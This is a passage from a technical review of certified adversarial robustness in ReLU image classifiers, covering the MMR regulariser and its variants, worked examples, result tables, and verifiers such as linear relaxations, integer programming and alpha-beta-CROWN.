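The parameters $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are target distances, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to cross-entropy. Choosing $\gamma_D < \gamma_B$ puts more emphasis on the region boundaries, which produces more inputs with $d_D \leq d_B$, where the one-region calculation is exact. If $d_D > d_B$, the nearest decision hyperplane may not be part of the network's real decision boundary, so the second term increases only a proxy for the true distance. Croce and colleagues defend the proxy because its denominator estimates how fast the margin changes near $x$,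 and the local guarantee of Hein and Andriushchenko also depends on that rate. They note that Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had proposed a similar decision-boundary term as a general loss, without deriving it from a robustness guarantee.

### One training step on the example network

Suppose $P = (1, 0.5)$ and $R = (2, -0.2)$ are training inputs for the two-input network, both with true label 1. With $\gamma_B = \gamma_D = 0.5$ and $l_2$ distances, the penalties are:

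| Input | $d_B$ | $\bar d_D$ | Wall term | Decision term | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| $R$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

At $P$ only the decision term is active, so a gradient step, among other changes, raises the constant 3 in $f_1$ and lowers the weights 1 and 2 in $f_2$. This moves the decision line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 3$ away from $P$. At $R$ only the wall term is active, so a gradient step lowers the second hidden unit's bias and tilts its hyperplane, which moves the wall $x_2 = 0$ away from $R$. This step doesn't change the weights in $f_2$, because they have no effect on $d_B$.

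Lowering that bias by 0.3 moves the region boundary to $x_2 = 0.3$, which raises $d_B$ at $R$ to 0.5 and removes the penalty there. The minimal perturbation at $R$ also grows, from 0.626 to 0.894, because the second unit switches on later and adds less to $f_2$. But the boundary is then only 0.2 from $P$, whose penalty rises from 0.106 to 0.6, so the total penalty for the two inputs falls only from 0.706 to 0.6.

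No horizontal wall between $P$ and $R$ can be 0.5 from both, since their heights differ by only 0.7. The inputs are 1.22 apart, however, so a tilted wall along their perpendicular bisector is 0.61 from each. More generally, if a first-layer unit is on at one training input and off at another, the distance from its hyperplane to the nearer input is at most half the distance between the inputs. If $\gamma_B$ is larger than this limit, the wall term can reach zero at both inputs only if every first-layer unit is in the same state at both.

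### Moving many hyperplanes at once

In a large network, pushing only the nearest wall would be slow. In the uniform model with 1,024 units and distances between 0 and 2, about 256 hyperplanes are within 0.5 of an input. The penalty above gives a gradient for only the nearest of them, and the next is on average only 0.002 further away. Croce and colleagues therefore train with an averaged version,

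$$\text{kMMR}(x) = \sum_{i \leq k_B} \frac{h\bigl(d_B^i(x)/\gamma_B\bigr)}{k_B} + \sum_{i \leq k_D} \frac{h\bigl(\bar d_D^i(x)/\gamma_D\bigr)}{k_D},$$

where $h(t) = \max(0,\ 1 - t)$ as before, $d_B^i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest hidden-unit hyperplane, and $\bar d_D^i$ is the corresponding signed distance for decision hyperplanes.

They train for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and set $k_D$ to the number of classes. During training, $k_B$ falls linearly from 10% to 2% of the hidden units, or from about 102 to about 20 in a network with 1,024. The penalty's weight rises from $\lambda/10$ to $\lambda$ over the first ten epochs. They report that both schedules make training more stable.

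Averaging reduces the weight of a single close wall. At $R$ the walls are 0.2 and 2 away, so with $k_B = 2$ the wall term is $(0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3$ instead of 0.6. Since $k_B$ never falls to 1, training never concentrates on $d_B$ alone. This suits certificates that reach beyond one region, because they need most units, not all, to be stable throughout the ball. Croce and Hein (2019) add in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* that pushing many hyperplanes also changes the neighbouring regions, which a search beyond the first polytope has to cross.

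Croce and colleagues plotted the regions of networks with 1,024 hidden units on a plane through three MNIST training images, and the regions are visibly larger after MMR training. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) studies the opposite intervention and proves that moving the surfaces where units switch on or off closer to data points increases the complexity of the regions there.

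### Choosing the parameters

Croce and colleagues searched over a grid of parameters for each dataset and network. The best values of $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ were equal, and usually 1.5 to 2 times the target certification radius. The example commands in the public code of Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) use both ends of this range for a target $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1. They set $\gamma_B = \gamma_D = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ for a convolutional network on MNIST, and $\gamma_B = \gamma_D = 0.15$ and $\lambda = 1$ for a network with one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST.

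Setting $\gamma$ above the target is reasonable for two reasons. The penalty competes with cross-entropy, so many training inputs will end up closer than $\gamma$ to a boundary, and test inputs may be closer still. Increasing $\lambda$ helps only up to a point. On the MNIST convolutional network with both gammas at 0.15, the classifier became less robust when $\lambda$ rose from 2 to 3.

The choice of norm also shapes the weights. For $l_\infty$ robustness, both distances have an $l_1$ norm in the denominator, and a weight vector with few non-zero entries has a small $l_1$ norm relative to its Euclidean length. This may be why the convolutional filters of the $l_\infty$ MMR networks are very sparse. Croce and colleagues found that on MNIST the sparsity extended to the second convolutional layer, which it did not with the other training methods they compared.

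### What the penalty costs to compute

MMR requires the weight vectors $V_i^{(l)}$ and their gradients at every training input. For a network with $L$ layers of $n$ units and $d$ inputs, Liu and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of $L n^2 d$ operations, compared with $L n^2$ for an ordinary forward pass. Measuring the distances adds only $L n d$. Wong and Kolter's method takes on the order of $L^2 n^3$ operations.

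By this count, Wong and Kolter's method takes $Ln/d$ times as much computation as MMR, where $Ln/d$ is the number of hidden units divided by the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues assume that layers are much wider than the input, but those in the test networks are not. For 1,024 hidden units and 784 pixels the factor is about 1.3, and for a colour photograph with 3,072 input values it falls below 1. These are orders of growth for fully connected layers and are a poor guide to actual running times. They still show that MMR would need a lot of computation for high-resolution images even if the network stayed the same size.

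### Combining MMR with adversarial training

Croce and colleagues combine MMR with adversarial training by filling half of each training batch with adversarial examples from a PGD attack at the target radius. The attack takes 40 steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 7 on the colour datasets.

The table gives two average $l_2$ distances for each network over 1,000 test images. The first is a certified radius, mostly from Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and the second is the size of the perturbation that the Carlini-Wagner attack found. Where the one-region calculation gave an exact minimum, Croce and colleagues used that minimum for both. The true average minimal perturbation is between the two averages.

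| Data and network | Ordinary | Adversarial | MMR | MMR and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.34 to 0.98 | 0.25 to 1.23 | 0.69 to 1.69 | 0.70 to 1.70 |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.13 to 0.70 | 0.14 to 1.59 | 0.48 to 1.48 | 0.40 to 1.60 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.04 to 1.03 | 0.14 to 1.67 | 0.38 to 1.70 | 0.38 to 1.86 |
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 0.33 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.69 to 0.69 | 0.72 to 0.72 |
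| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.06 to 0.43 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.59 | 0.11 to 0.62 |

Adversarial training alone increased the average perturbation the attack needed on every network in the table, but it had little effect on the average certified radius and lowered it on the MNIST network with one hidden layer. MMR raised both averages on every network. Adding adversarial training to MMR changed little on most networks, and on the ten-layer MNIST network it raised the attack average but lowered the certified one. It helped most on the Fashion-MNIST network with one hidden layer, where the average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.66 and the attack average from 0.85 to 1.45.

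### Training without the wall term

Croce and colleagues trained networks with only the second term of MMR, $d_D$, to test whether it was enough to push the decision boundary away from the data. The certified radii in the table are averages from Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and the attack is again Carlini-Wagner.

| Data | Hidden layers | Penalty | Clean error | Certified radius | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
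| MNIST | 1 | both terms | 1.51% | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 1 | $d_D$ only | 0.93% | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | both terms | 1.87% | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| MNIST | 10 | $d_D$ only | 1.21% | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | both terms | 10.22% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | $d_D$ only | 9.83% | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | both terms | 11.73% | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | $d_D$ only | 10.32% | 0.13 | 1.15 |
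| Traffic signs | 1 | both terms | 11.15% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | $d_D$ only | 12.09% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | both terms | 12.82% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | $d_D$ only | 12.41% | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Dropping the wall term lowered the certified radius on all six networks. On MNIST with one hidden layer, the radius fell from 0.69 to 0.35, while the average size of the perturbations the attack needed stayed at 1.69. The attack's results show no consistent difference between networks trained with and without the term. The wall term therefore makes robustness easier to prove, but this experiment does not show that it makes a network harder to attack.

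The comparison is also inexact because the paired networks don't have equal clean error. Croce and colleagues chose models with similar clean error, but dropping the wall term on the first MNIST network cut it from 1.51% to 0.93%, and the $d_D$-only networks had lower clean error in five of the six pairs. With a larger $\lambda$ or $\gamma_D$, some of them might have reached a larger certified radius at lower accuracy. This possibility can't explain the result for the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, where the full penalty did better on both clean error and certified radius. It also seems unlikely to explain the results for the ten-layer networks for clothing and traffic signs, whose certified radii were about five times larger with the wall term.

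The certified radius grew mostly because units stay stable over a larger ball, which tightens the relaxation. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer, a single region still certifies an average radius of only 0.22.

### How often is the answer exact?

The one-region calculation gives the exact minimal perturbation when $d_D \leq d_B$. The table gives the share of test images where this condition holds in $l_2$ after MMR training, with the share after ordinary training in brackets.

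| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | German Traffic Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | 0.20% (0.02%) | 11.22% (0.37%) | 99.97% (1.12%) |
| 10 hidden layers | 0.06% (0.02%) | 9.90% (0.04%) | 94.86% (0.14%) |
| Convolutional | 0.00% (0.00%) | 0.09% (0.00%) | 0.00% (0.00%) |

For the network with 99.97%, Croce and colleagues also give a count of 12,596 out of 12,630 images, which is 99.73%. Both percentages must include images that the network misclassifies, since its clean error is 11.15%. For those images, the exact distance is the distance to the nearest change of class and does not measure how robust a correct answer is.

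A network can have a high share of exact answers without being robust, because its regions don't have to extend as far to meet the condition when the decision boundary is close. On MNIST, the attack's perturbations average 1.69 and the one-region bound averages 0.22, so a typical region might have to extend almost eight times as far to reach the decision boundary. On the traffic signs, the decision boundary is only 0.69 away on average, and MMR has pushed the region boundaries beyond it for nearly every image.

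Exact distances can also be used to test relaxations. On the traffic-sign networks, they were only 0.6% to 0.7% larger than Wong and Kolter's lower bounds, and on the Fashion-MNIST networks about 7% larger. On MNIST the difference was 14%, but that figure comes from about 20 images, the 0.20% of the test set with exact answers.

### Auditing the Carlini-Wagner attack

Croce and colleagues found the errors of the Carlini-Wagner attack mentioned earlier by comparing its perturbations with the exact minima on the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer. They ran the attack using its authors' settings, with 10,000 optimisation steps and 20 rounds of adjusting the balance between changing the class and keeping the perturbation small. Its perturbation was at least 10% larger than the minimum on 18.5% of the images with a known minimum, and at least 20% larger on 9.1%.

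Errors of this size can change a robustness score. If an image's minimal perturbation is 0.19 but the attack returns 0.21, an evaluation at radius 0.2 that relies on this attack will wrongly count the image as robust.

These cases should have been easy, because when $d_D \leq d_B$ the network is affine all the way from the input to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and the attack only has to find the nearest point on a hyperplane within the pixel limits. An attack that linearises the network at the input, like the one by Croce and Hein described earlier, would move directly towards that point on its first step. The Carlini-Wagner attack still missed by 10% or more on almost a fifth of the images, even though no region boundaries lay in the way. The audit covers one attack on one small network with unusually large regions, so the percentages may not carry over to other networks.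 GeoCert's exact search on small MNIST networks revealed a similar weakness in the same attack.

### Guarantees in several norms at once

MMR uses one norm at a time, and its certificates do not automatically extend to other norms. Croce and Hein tested the MNIST convolutional network trained with $l_\infty$ MMR. Verifiers certified all but 6.0% of the test images at $l_\infty$ radius 0.1, but none at $l_2$ radius 0.3. Attacks at that $l_2$ radius raised the error to only 5.2%.

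Croce and Hein's solution relies on the walls being flat. Suppose a hyperplane misses both an $l_1$ ball and an $l_\infty$ ball around $x$. The two balls have the same centre, so they are on the same side of it, and so is their convex hull (the smallest convex set containing both). Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$ be the one-region certificates $\min(d_B, d_D)$ in the two norms at a correctly classified input. If $\rho_\infty < \rho_1 < d\rho_\infty$, the largest $l_p$ ball inside the hull gives a certified radius of

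$$\frac{\rho_1}{\left(\rho_1/\rho_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\rho_1/\rho_\infty$. In $l_2$ this is close to $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_\infty}$.

At $P$ in the two-input network, $\rho_1 = 1/2$ and $\rho_\infty = 1/3$, so the ratio is 1.5 and $\alpha = 0.5$. The formula gives $0.5/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.447$, which is exactly the size of the minimal $l_2$ perturbation. In high dimensions, the convex hull of the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ balls contains a much larger $l_2$ ball than their union does. For 784 pixels, with $\rho_1 = 1$ and $\rho_\infty = 0.1$, the largest $l_2$ ball has a radius of 0.316 in the convex hull and 0.105 in the union.

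The training penalty, MMR-Universal, sums $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ versions of MMR, each with its own weight and target distance. The best target distances were usually between 1 and 2 times the radii to be certified. MMR-Universal was the only method tested that gave non-trivial certificates for the $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ balls together on all four datasets, but it also raised clean error.

### What fails to scale

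Convolutional networks yield no exact answers. The convolutional network used on MNIST has about 4,800 hidden units, compared with 1,024 in the fully connected networks, so $d_B$ is a minimum over many more hyperplanes.

Certified radii from the relaxation also improve less on some convolutional networks. On traffic signs, MMR doubled the average certified radius for the network with one hidden layer but raised it only from 0.06 to 0.09 for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average rose from 0.02 to 0.16, but clean error rose from 26% to 42%.

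Croce and Hein trained MMR-Universal on a larger convolutional architecture and found no significant improvement. However, they verified these networks using only the relaxation, because verification takes more computation as networks grow, and the looser bounds may have hidden some improvement. For one MNIST network trained with both MMR and adversarial examples, Croce and colleagues had to use the model from epoch 50 because of optimisation problems later in training.

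MMR also applies only to piecewise affine networks. Liu and colleagues could not use it on sigmoid or tanh networks, because smooth activations do not produce the polytopes that MMR enlarges.

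## Do larger polytopes help other verifiers?

On convolutional networks, MMR moves many walls away from the data, but it does not push the nearest wall far enough for the one-region calculation to give exact answers. Moving the walls still helps verifiers that allow units to switch inside the ball. These include relaxation verifiers, which bound the network's outputs over the whole ball and may fail to certify robust inputs, and complete verifiers, which settle every input given enough time.

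### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation verifier computes a range of possible values for every unit, starting with the range of each input within the ball and working forward through the layers. To find a unit's upper bound, it uses the highest value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest value of every input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the lower bound. The ReLU then raises any negative bound to zero.

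At $R = (2, -0.2)$ in the two-input network, an $l_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ gives the hidden units the ranges $[2 - r,\ 2 + r]$ and $[-0.2 - r,\ -0.2 + r]$. For $r$ between 0.2 and 2, the unit for $x_1$ stays on and the output of the unit for $x_2$ lies between 0 and $r - 0.2$. The margin is therefore at least

$$3 - (2 + r) - 2(r - 0.2) = 1.4 - 3r,$$

which is positive up to $r \approx 0.467$. That is the true $l_\infty$ distance to the decision boundary, whereas the one-region certificate is 0.2.

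Interval bounds are exact here because both units reach their highest values at the same corner of the ball, which isn't possible in most networks. Suppose two units have pre-activations $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and both are on throughout the ball. Their sum is $2x_1$, which can change by at most $2r$. Interval bounds let each unit change by $2r$ separately, so they allow the sum to change by $4r$. This error arises even though neither unit switches, so large linear regions alone do not make interval bounds tight.

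### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation avoids this error by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. Stable units are affine and need no approximation. For an unstable unit whose pre-activation $z$ lies in $[l, u]$, with $l < 0 < u$, the verifier uses one line below the ReLU and one above it:

$$\alpha z \ \leq\ \max(0, z)\ \leq\ \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

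It works backwards from the margin, replacing each unstable unit with whichever line gives the lower margin. This produces an affine function of the input that never exceeds the true margin, and the dual norm gives this function's minimum over the ball. Applying the same procedure to the earlier layers gives the ranges $[l, u]$.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that several well-known verifiers follow this scheme and differ mainly in the slope $\alpha$. Wong and Kolter's method allows any slope between 0 and 1. FastLin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, and CROWN chooses the slope adaptively for each unit.

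At $R$ in $l_2$, only the unit for $x_2$ is unstable. Substituting its upper line gives a margin of at least

$$1.2 - r - \sqrt{r^2 + (r - 0.2)^2},$$

which reaches zero at $r = \sqrt{2.4} - 1 \approx 0.549$. Interval bounds certify only 0.467 in $l_2$, because they replace the round ball with the square around it.

| Certificate at $R$ | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.2 | 0.2 |
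| Interval bounds | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.467 | 0.549 |
| True distance | 0.467 | 0.626 |

Ignoring pixel limits, a linear relaxation of this kind always certifies a radius at least as large as the one-region calculation does. At any radius below $d_B$, the ranges of the first-layer units are exact, so the verifier identifies them all as stable. The second layer's pre-activations are then exactly affine, so their ranges are exact too, and the same holds for each later layer. The verifier therefore obtains the same affine function as the one-region calculation and certifies at least $\min(d_B, d_D)$. The one-region calculation cannot certify a radius beyond $d_B$, whereas the relaxation becomes looser there but may still succeed.

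### One binary variable per unstable unit

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a complete verifier. They write the output $y$ of an unstable unit using a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq z, \quad y \leq u\,a, \quad y \leq z - l\,(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

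Setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$, and setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$. Stable units don't need this variable. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line. A solver can therefore start with this linear relaxation and fix variables at 0 or 1 only where the relaxation is inconclusive.

At $R$, a ball with a radius between 0.2 and 2 needs one binary variable, whose two values correspond to the two regions the ball intersects. With $k$ unstable units there are up to $2^k$ combinations of values, but a bound on one partial combination can rule out many of them at once, whereas GeoCert and the projection method examine regions one at a time.

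### From distant walls to stable units

Pushing a unit's region boundary out of the ball makes the unit stable. For deeper units, the earlier units must also be stable, or the verifier must show that bends in the boundary don't bring it back into the ball. Croce and colleagues point out that unstable units are the main thing that slows down an integer-programming solver.

Moving a wall helps a relaxation even if the wall stays inside the ball. Take a unit whose weight vector has dual norm 1 and whose wall is at distance $t$ from the input, in a ball of radius $r > t$. The largest gap between its ReLU and the upper line is

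$$\frac{r^2 - t^2}{2r}.$$

For $r = 0.1$, the gap is 0.05 if the wall passes through the input, 0.0375 if it is 0.05 away and 0.0095 if it is 0.09 away. In deep networks, loose ranges in one layer also widen the ranges in later layers, so extra unstable units in early layers can create more in later ones.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many units were unstable and how long verification took on MNIST at $l_\infty$ radius 0.1:

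| Network | Training | Hidden units | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Wong and Kolter | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Wong and Kolter | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 | Semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

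The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable units took almost 40 times as long. The total number of units predicted the time poorly, since the network with 48,064 units took about a seventh as long as the one with 500. Time also depended on how many of the nine rival classes the ranges alone could rule out, which was 6.6 on the faster small convolutional network and 3.1 on the slower one.

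In another test, they kept the same network but changed the verifier, computing the ranges over all valid images instead of over the ball. The solver could then no longer use units that are stable only near the input. On the faster small convolutional network, the average number of search steps rose from about 2 to 650 and the average time from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting the hour spent computing the reusable ranges. With ranges computed over the ball, the solver needed no search steps for at least half of the images.

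### A timing test with and without MMR

Croce and colleagues ran this verifier on the small convolutional architecture, trained on MNIST with different amounts of MMR. They gave the solver up to 120 seconds for each of 1,000 images at $l_\infty$ radius 0.1. Without MMR, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes in total and "certified" 1% of the images. With MMR, it took 35 to 79 minutes and "certified" 99.3% to 100%.

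At the limit of 120 seconds per image, 1,000 images take 2,000 minutes, so the solver timed out on nearly every image when verifying the ordinary network. MMR therefore made verification at least 25 times faster. The speedup may be much larger, because the ordinary network would have taken longer without the time limit.

In this test, an image counts as "certified" if the solver determined whether it was robust, even if the answer was no. The reported lower and upper bounds on the ordinary network's robust error were 1% and 100%. The upper bound means that the solver proved essentially no image robust, so the 1% must be images that it found not to be robust. The network may already get these images wrong without any perturbation, since an ordinary network of the same design has a clean error of 0.91%. On the MMR networks, a certified rate of 100% means that the solver left no image undecided,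 and some of those images were not robust.

The ordinary network was also unlikely to yield many certificates, because in the main experiments attacks broke 74% of the images on an ordinary network of this design at the same radius. An adversarially trained network is a fairer comparison. Attacks broke only 3.0% of the images on it, yet the verifiers could not prove any image robust. When Croce and colleagues combined adversarial training with MMR, the network resisted attacks about as well, and the proofs gave the same robust error as the attacks, 3.6%.

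Croce and colleagues attribute the easier verification to stable units, but sparse weights probably also contribute. They suspect that the sparse filters of MMR networks help both the relaxation and the integer program, and Tjeng and colleagues found that making weights sparser made networks easier to verify. A smaller $l_1$ norm narrows a unit's range in an $l_\infty$ ball even if the hyperplane where the unit switches on or off stays at the same distance.

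Larger polytopes did not help integer programming in $l_2$, where the solver reached its time limit on almost every image. An $l_2$ ball needs a quadratic constraint, unlike an $l_\infty$ ball, which needs only linear ones. For $l_2$, Croce and colleagues used only Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

### Certified radii on the same networks

In the earlier comparison on the MMR-trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, the average certified $l_2$ radius was 0.22 using one region, 0.29 using its neighbours as well, and 0.69 using the relaxation. Adding adversarial training raised these only slightly, to 0.25, 0.33 and 0.70. On the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, where there are hardly any switches to approximate, all three methods gave 0.69.

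The relaxation gains so much on MNIST because it treats each unit according to its effect on the scores. In an earlier example, a hidden unit $\max(0, x_1 - 1.01)$ added to the two-input network cut the one-region certificate at $P = (1, 0.5)$ to 0.01, whatever its weight $\eta$ in $f_2$. The relaxation distinguishes between a harmless unit and a harmful one:

| Weight $\eta$ | One region | Linear relaxation | True distance |
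|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.160 | 0.166 |

With these results, MMR became mainly a way to train networks for other verifiers. Croce and colleagues took their main robustness figures from the relaxation and the integer program rather than their own theorem. Fromherz and colleagues also used MMR-trained networks when they tested their projection method on clothing images.

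Relaxations usually work poorly on networks that weren't trained for them. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best relaxation bound in $l_\infty$ was less than half the true minimal perturbation. MMR is unusual because its networks get meaningful certificates from Wong and Kolter's bound, which it never uses during training, and from integer programming. Training for a particular verifier still helped in $l_2$, where networks trained with Wong and Kolter's loss mostly scored better under their relaxation. The ReLU-stability loss produces stable units more directly, by penalising instability.

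### The relaxation barrier

If relaxations are loose on ordinary networks, one could try to design tighter ones. Salman and colleagues studied how tight layer-wise relaxations can be, meaning those that approximate each ReLU separately. For a single unit, the tightest is the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line. Some verifiers work with the dual of the original problem without writing down a relaxation. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, these methods cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation does.

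The network at $R$ already shows this limit. In $l_2$, no layer-wise relaxation can certify more than 0.549 there, because the range of the unstable unit is exact and the margin depends only on the unit's upper line. The gap to 0.626 remains because the triangle omits the constraint that $x_2$ can reach its highest value only when $x_1$ is exactly 2.

To measure the limit of layer-wise relaxations on real networks, Salman and colleagues solved the tightest one exactly, using separate linear programs to find the ranges of the hidden units. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives robust error on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The integer program was limited to an hour per image, so it sometimes gave only a range for the error.

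| Training | $l_\infty$ radius | Integer program | Tightest layer-wise relaxation | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the tightest relaxation lowers Wong and Kolter's bound by about 9 to 10 percentage points, but the bound remains far above the true robust error. In a test on ten MNIST images, PGD found perturbations 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii on networks trained in these two ways. Part of that gap may come from the attack, but the integer program's results in the table show that much of the looseness comes from the relaxation.

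The barrier constrains only the verifier. A relaxation is loose only at unstable units, so it is exact when no unit is unstable over the ball. Training can therefore reduce the gap without changing the verifier, as the bottom row of the table shows. Salman and colleagues add that training can succeed even with a loose bound, since networks trained on interval bounds had reached some of the best certified results of the time.

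### Getting past the barrier

Recent verifiers combine relaxation with branching. If a relaxation fails, they split the problem into one case where a chosen unit is on and one where it is off, and relax each case. At $R$, one split is enough to certify robustness up to the true distance, 0.626. With the unit for $x_2$ off, the margin, $3 - x_1$, stays positive up to radius 1. With it on, the margin, $3 - x_1 - 2x_2$, stays positive up to 0.626. According to *E-Globe* (2026), most rules for choosing which unit to split are heuristics based on the expected improvement in the bound.

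α,β-CROWN is the leading tool of this kind. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, includes the on/off decisions in its bounds, and adds constraints called cutting planes. On smaller networks it can also use integer programming. It can split the input space instead of the units, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a GPU can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

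α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition had grown from eight teams in 2025, the number given by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to eleven. The organisers also ranked a deliberately simple tool that tries PGD and then a linear relaxation, with no branching. It came ninth of thirteen.

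The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from small test networks with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The residual networks for small colour photographs had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The tools attempted networks of these sizes, but a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool settled its test cases.

Tjeng and colleagues had already run their complete verifier on a residual network with 107,496 hidden units, and it timed out on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images at $l_\infty$ radius 8/255. However, the network misclassified 72.9% of the unperturbed images. The result shows that a complete verifier can handle a network this large if training has made it easy to verify, but not that it can handle an accurate network of the same size.

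Other verifiers get past the barrier by considering several units together. In $l_2$, the possible pre-activations of the first layer form a stretched and rotated ball, but α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with adjustable slopes, draws its lines for the box around that shape. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of a box around a round ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the rotated shape and optimise the lines for it. Solving the resulting semidefinite program exactly would take too long, so they replace its main constraint with a stricter one that is faster to check.

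The table gives the share of images that each method proved to be correctly classified and robust in $l_2$. Methods that branch had 150 seconds per image. β-CROWN adds branching to α-CROWN. The last column gives the upper bound on this share from attacks.

| Data and training | Radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | New method | New method with branching | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
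| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the new method closes most of the gap between robustness and provable robustness without changing the linear regions. The case for enlarging regions is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, at least for small networks at small $l_2$ radii. On CIFAR-10, a gap of about 14 percentage points remains at both radii.

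Small slopes, like large regions, can also make a network easy to verify. Chiu and colleagues tested networks trained to have small slopes everywhere, using a bound that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices and does not depend on the hidden units' states. On one MNIST network at $l_2$ radius 0.3, this bound proved 77.5% of the images robust in 0.1 seconds each, while α-CROWN proved none and β-CROWN 16.5%. The same bound proved no images robust on the networks in the table above, which were trained without limits on their slopes.

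Unstable units still limit verifiers that rely on linear relaxation. Chiu and colleagues note that branching and cutting planes help greatly at small radii but usually help less as the radius grows, because the number of unstable units rises quickly and the relaxations loosen. Pushing region boundaries away from the data makes that rise start at a larger radius.

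## Which other regularisers enlarge the region in which a network is stable?

MMR enlarges a region by penalising walls that are close to a training input. Other methods use a smoother penalty on the walls, replace the exact region with one computed from bounds, or remove walls from the network.

### Keeping the gradient constant

People often explain a network's prediction using its gradient with respect to the input, which indicates how much each pixel matters. This explanation is of little use if a tiny change to the image completely changes the gradient. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* therefore tries to keep the gradient constant over as large an $l_2$ ball as possible. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within the ball of radius $d_B(x)$ around $x$.

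Write $t_i$ for the pre-activation of hidden unit $i$ at $x$ and $V_i$ for its weight vector there, so that $d_B(x) = \min_i |t_i|/\|V_i\|_2$. One could simply subtract a multiple of $d_B$ from the training loss, but this is hard to optimise. Only the nearest wall gives a gradient, and the quotient can grow without limit as $\|V_i\|_2$ shrinks. The paper borrows a solution from support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that maximise the distance to the nearest training points. If every $|t_i|$ is at least 1, then $d_B$ is at least $1/\max_i\|V_i\|_2$, so it is enough to make the weight vectors short. A hinge replaces the strict requirement on $|t_i|$, and the penalty for unit $i$ becomes

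$$\|V_i\|_2^2 + C\max(0,\ 1 - |t_i|).$$

The method, called ROLL (for "robust local linearity"), averages this over the units with the highest penalties, or over all of them.

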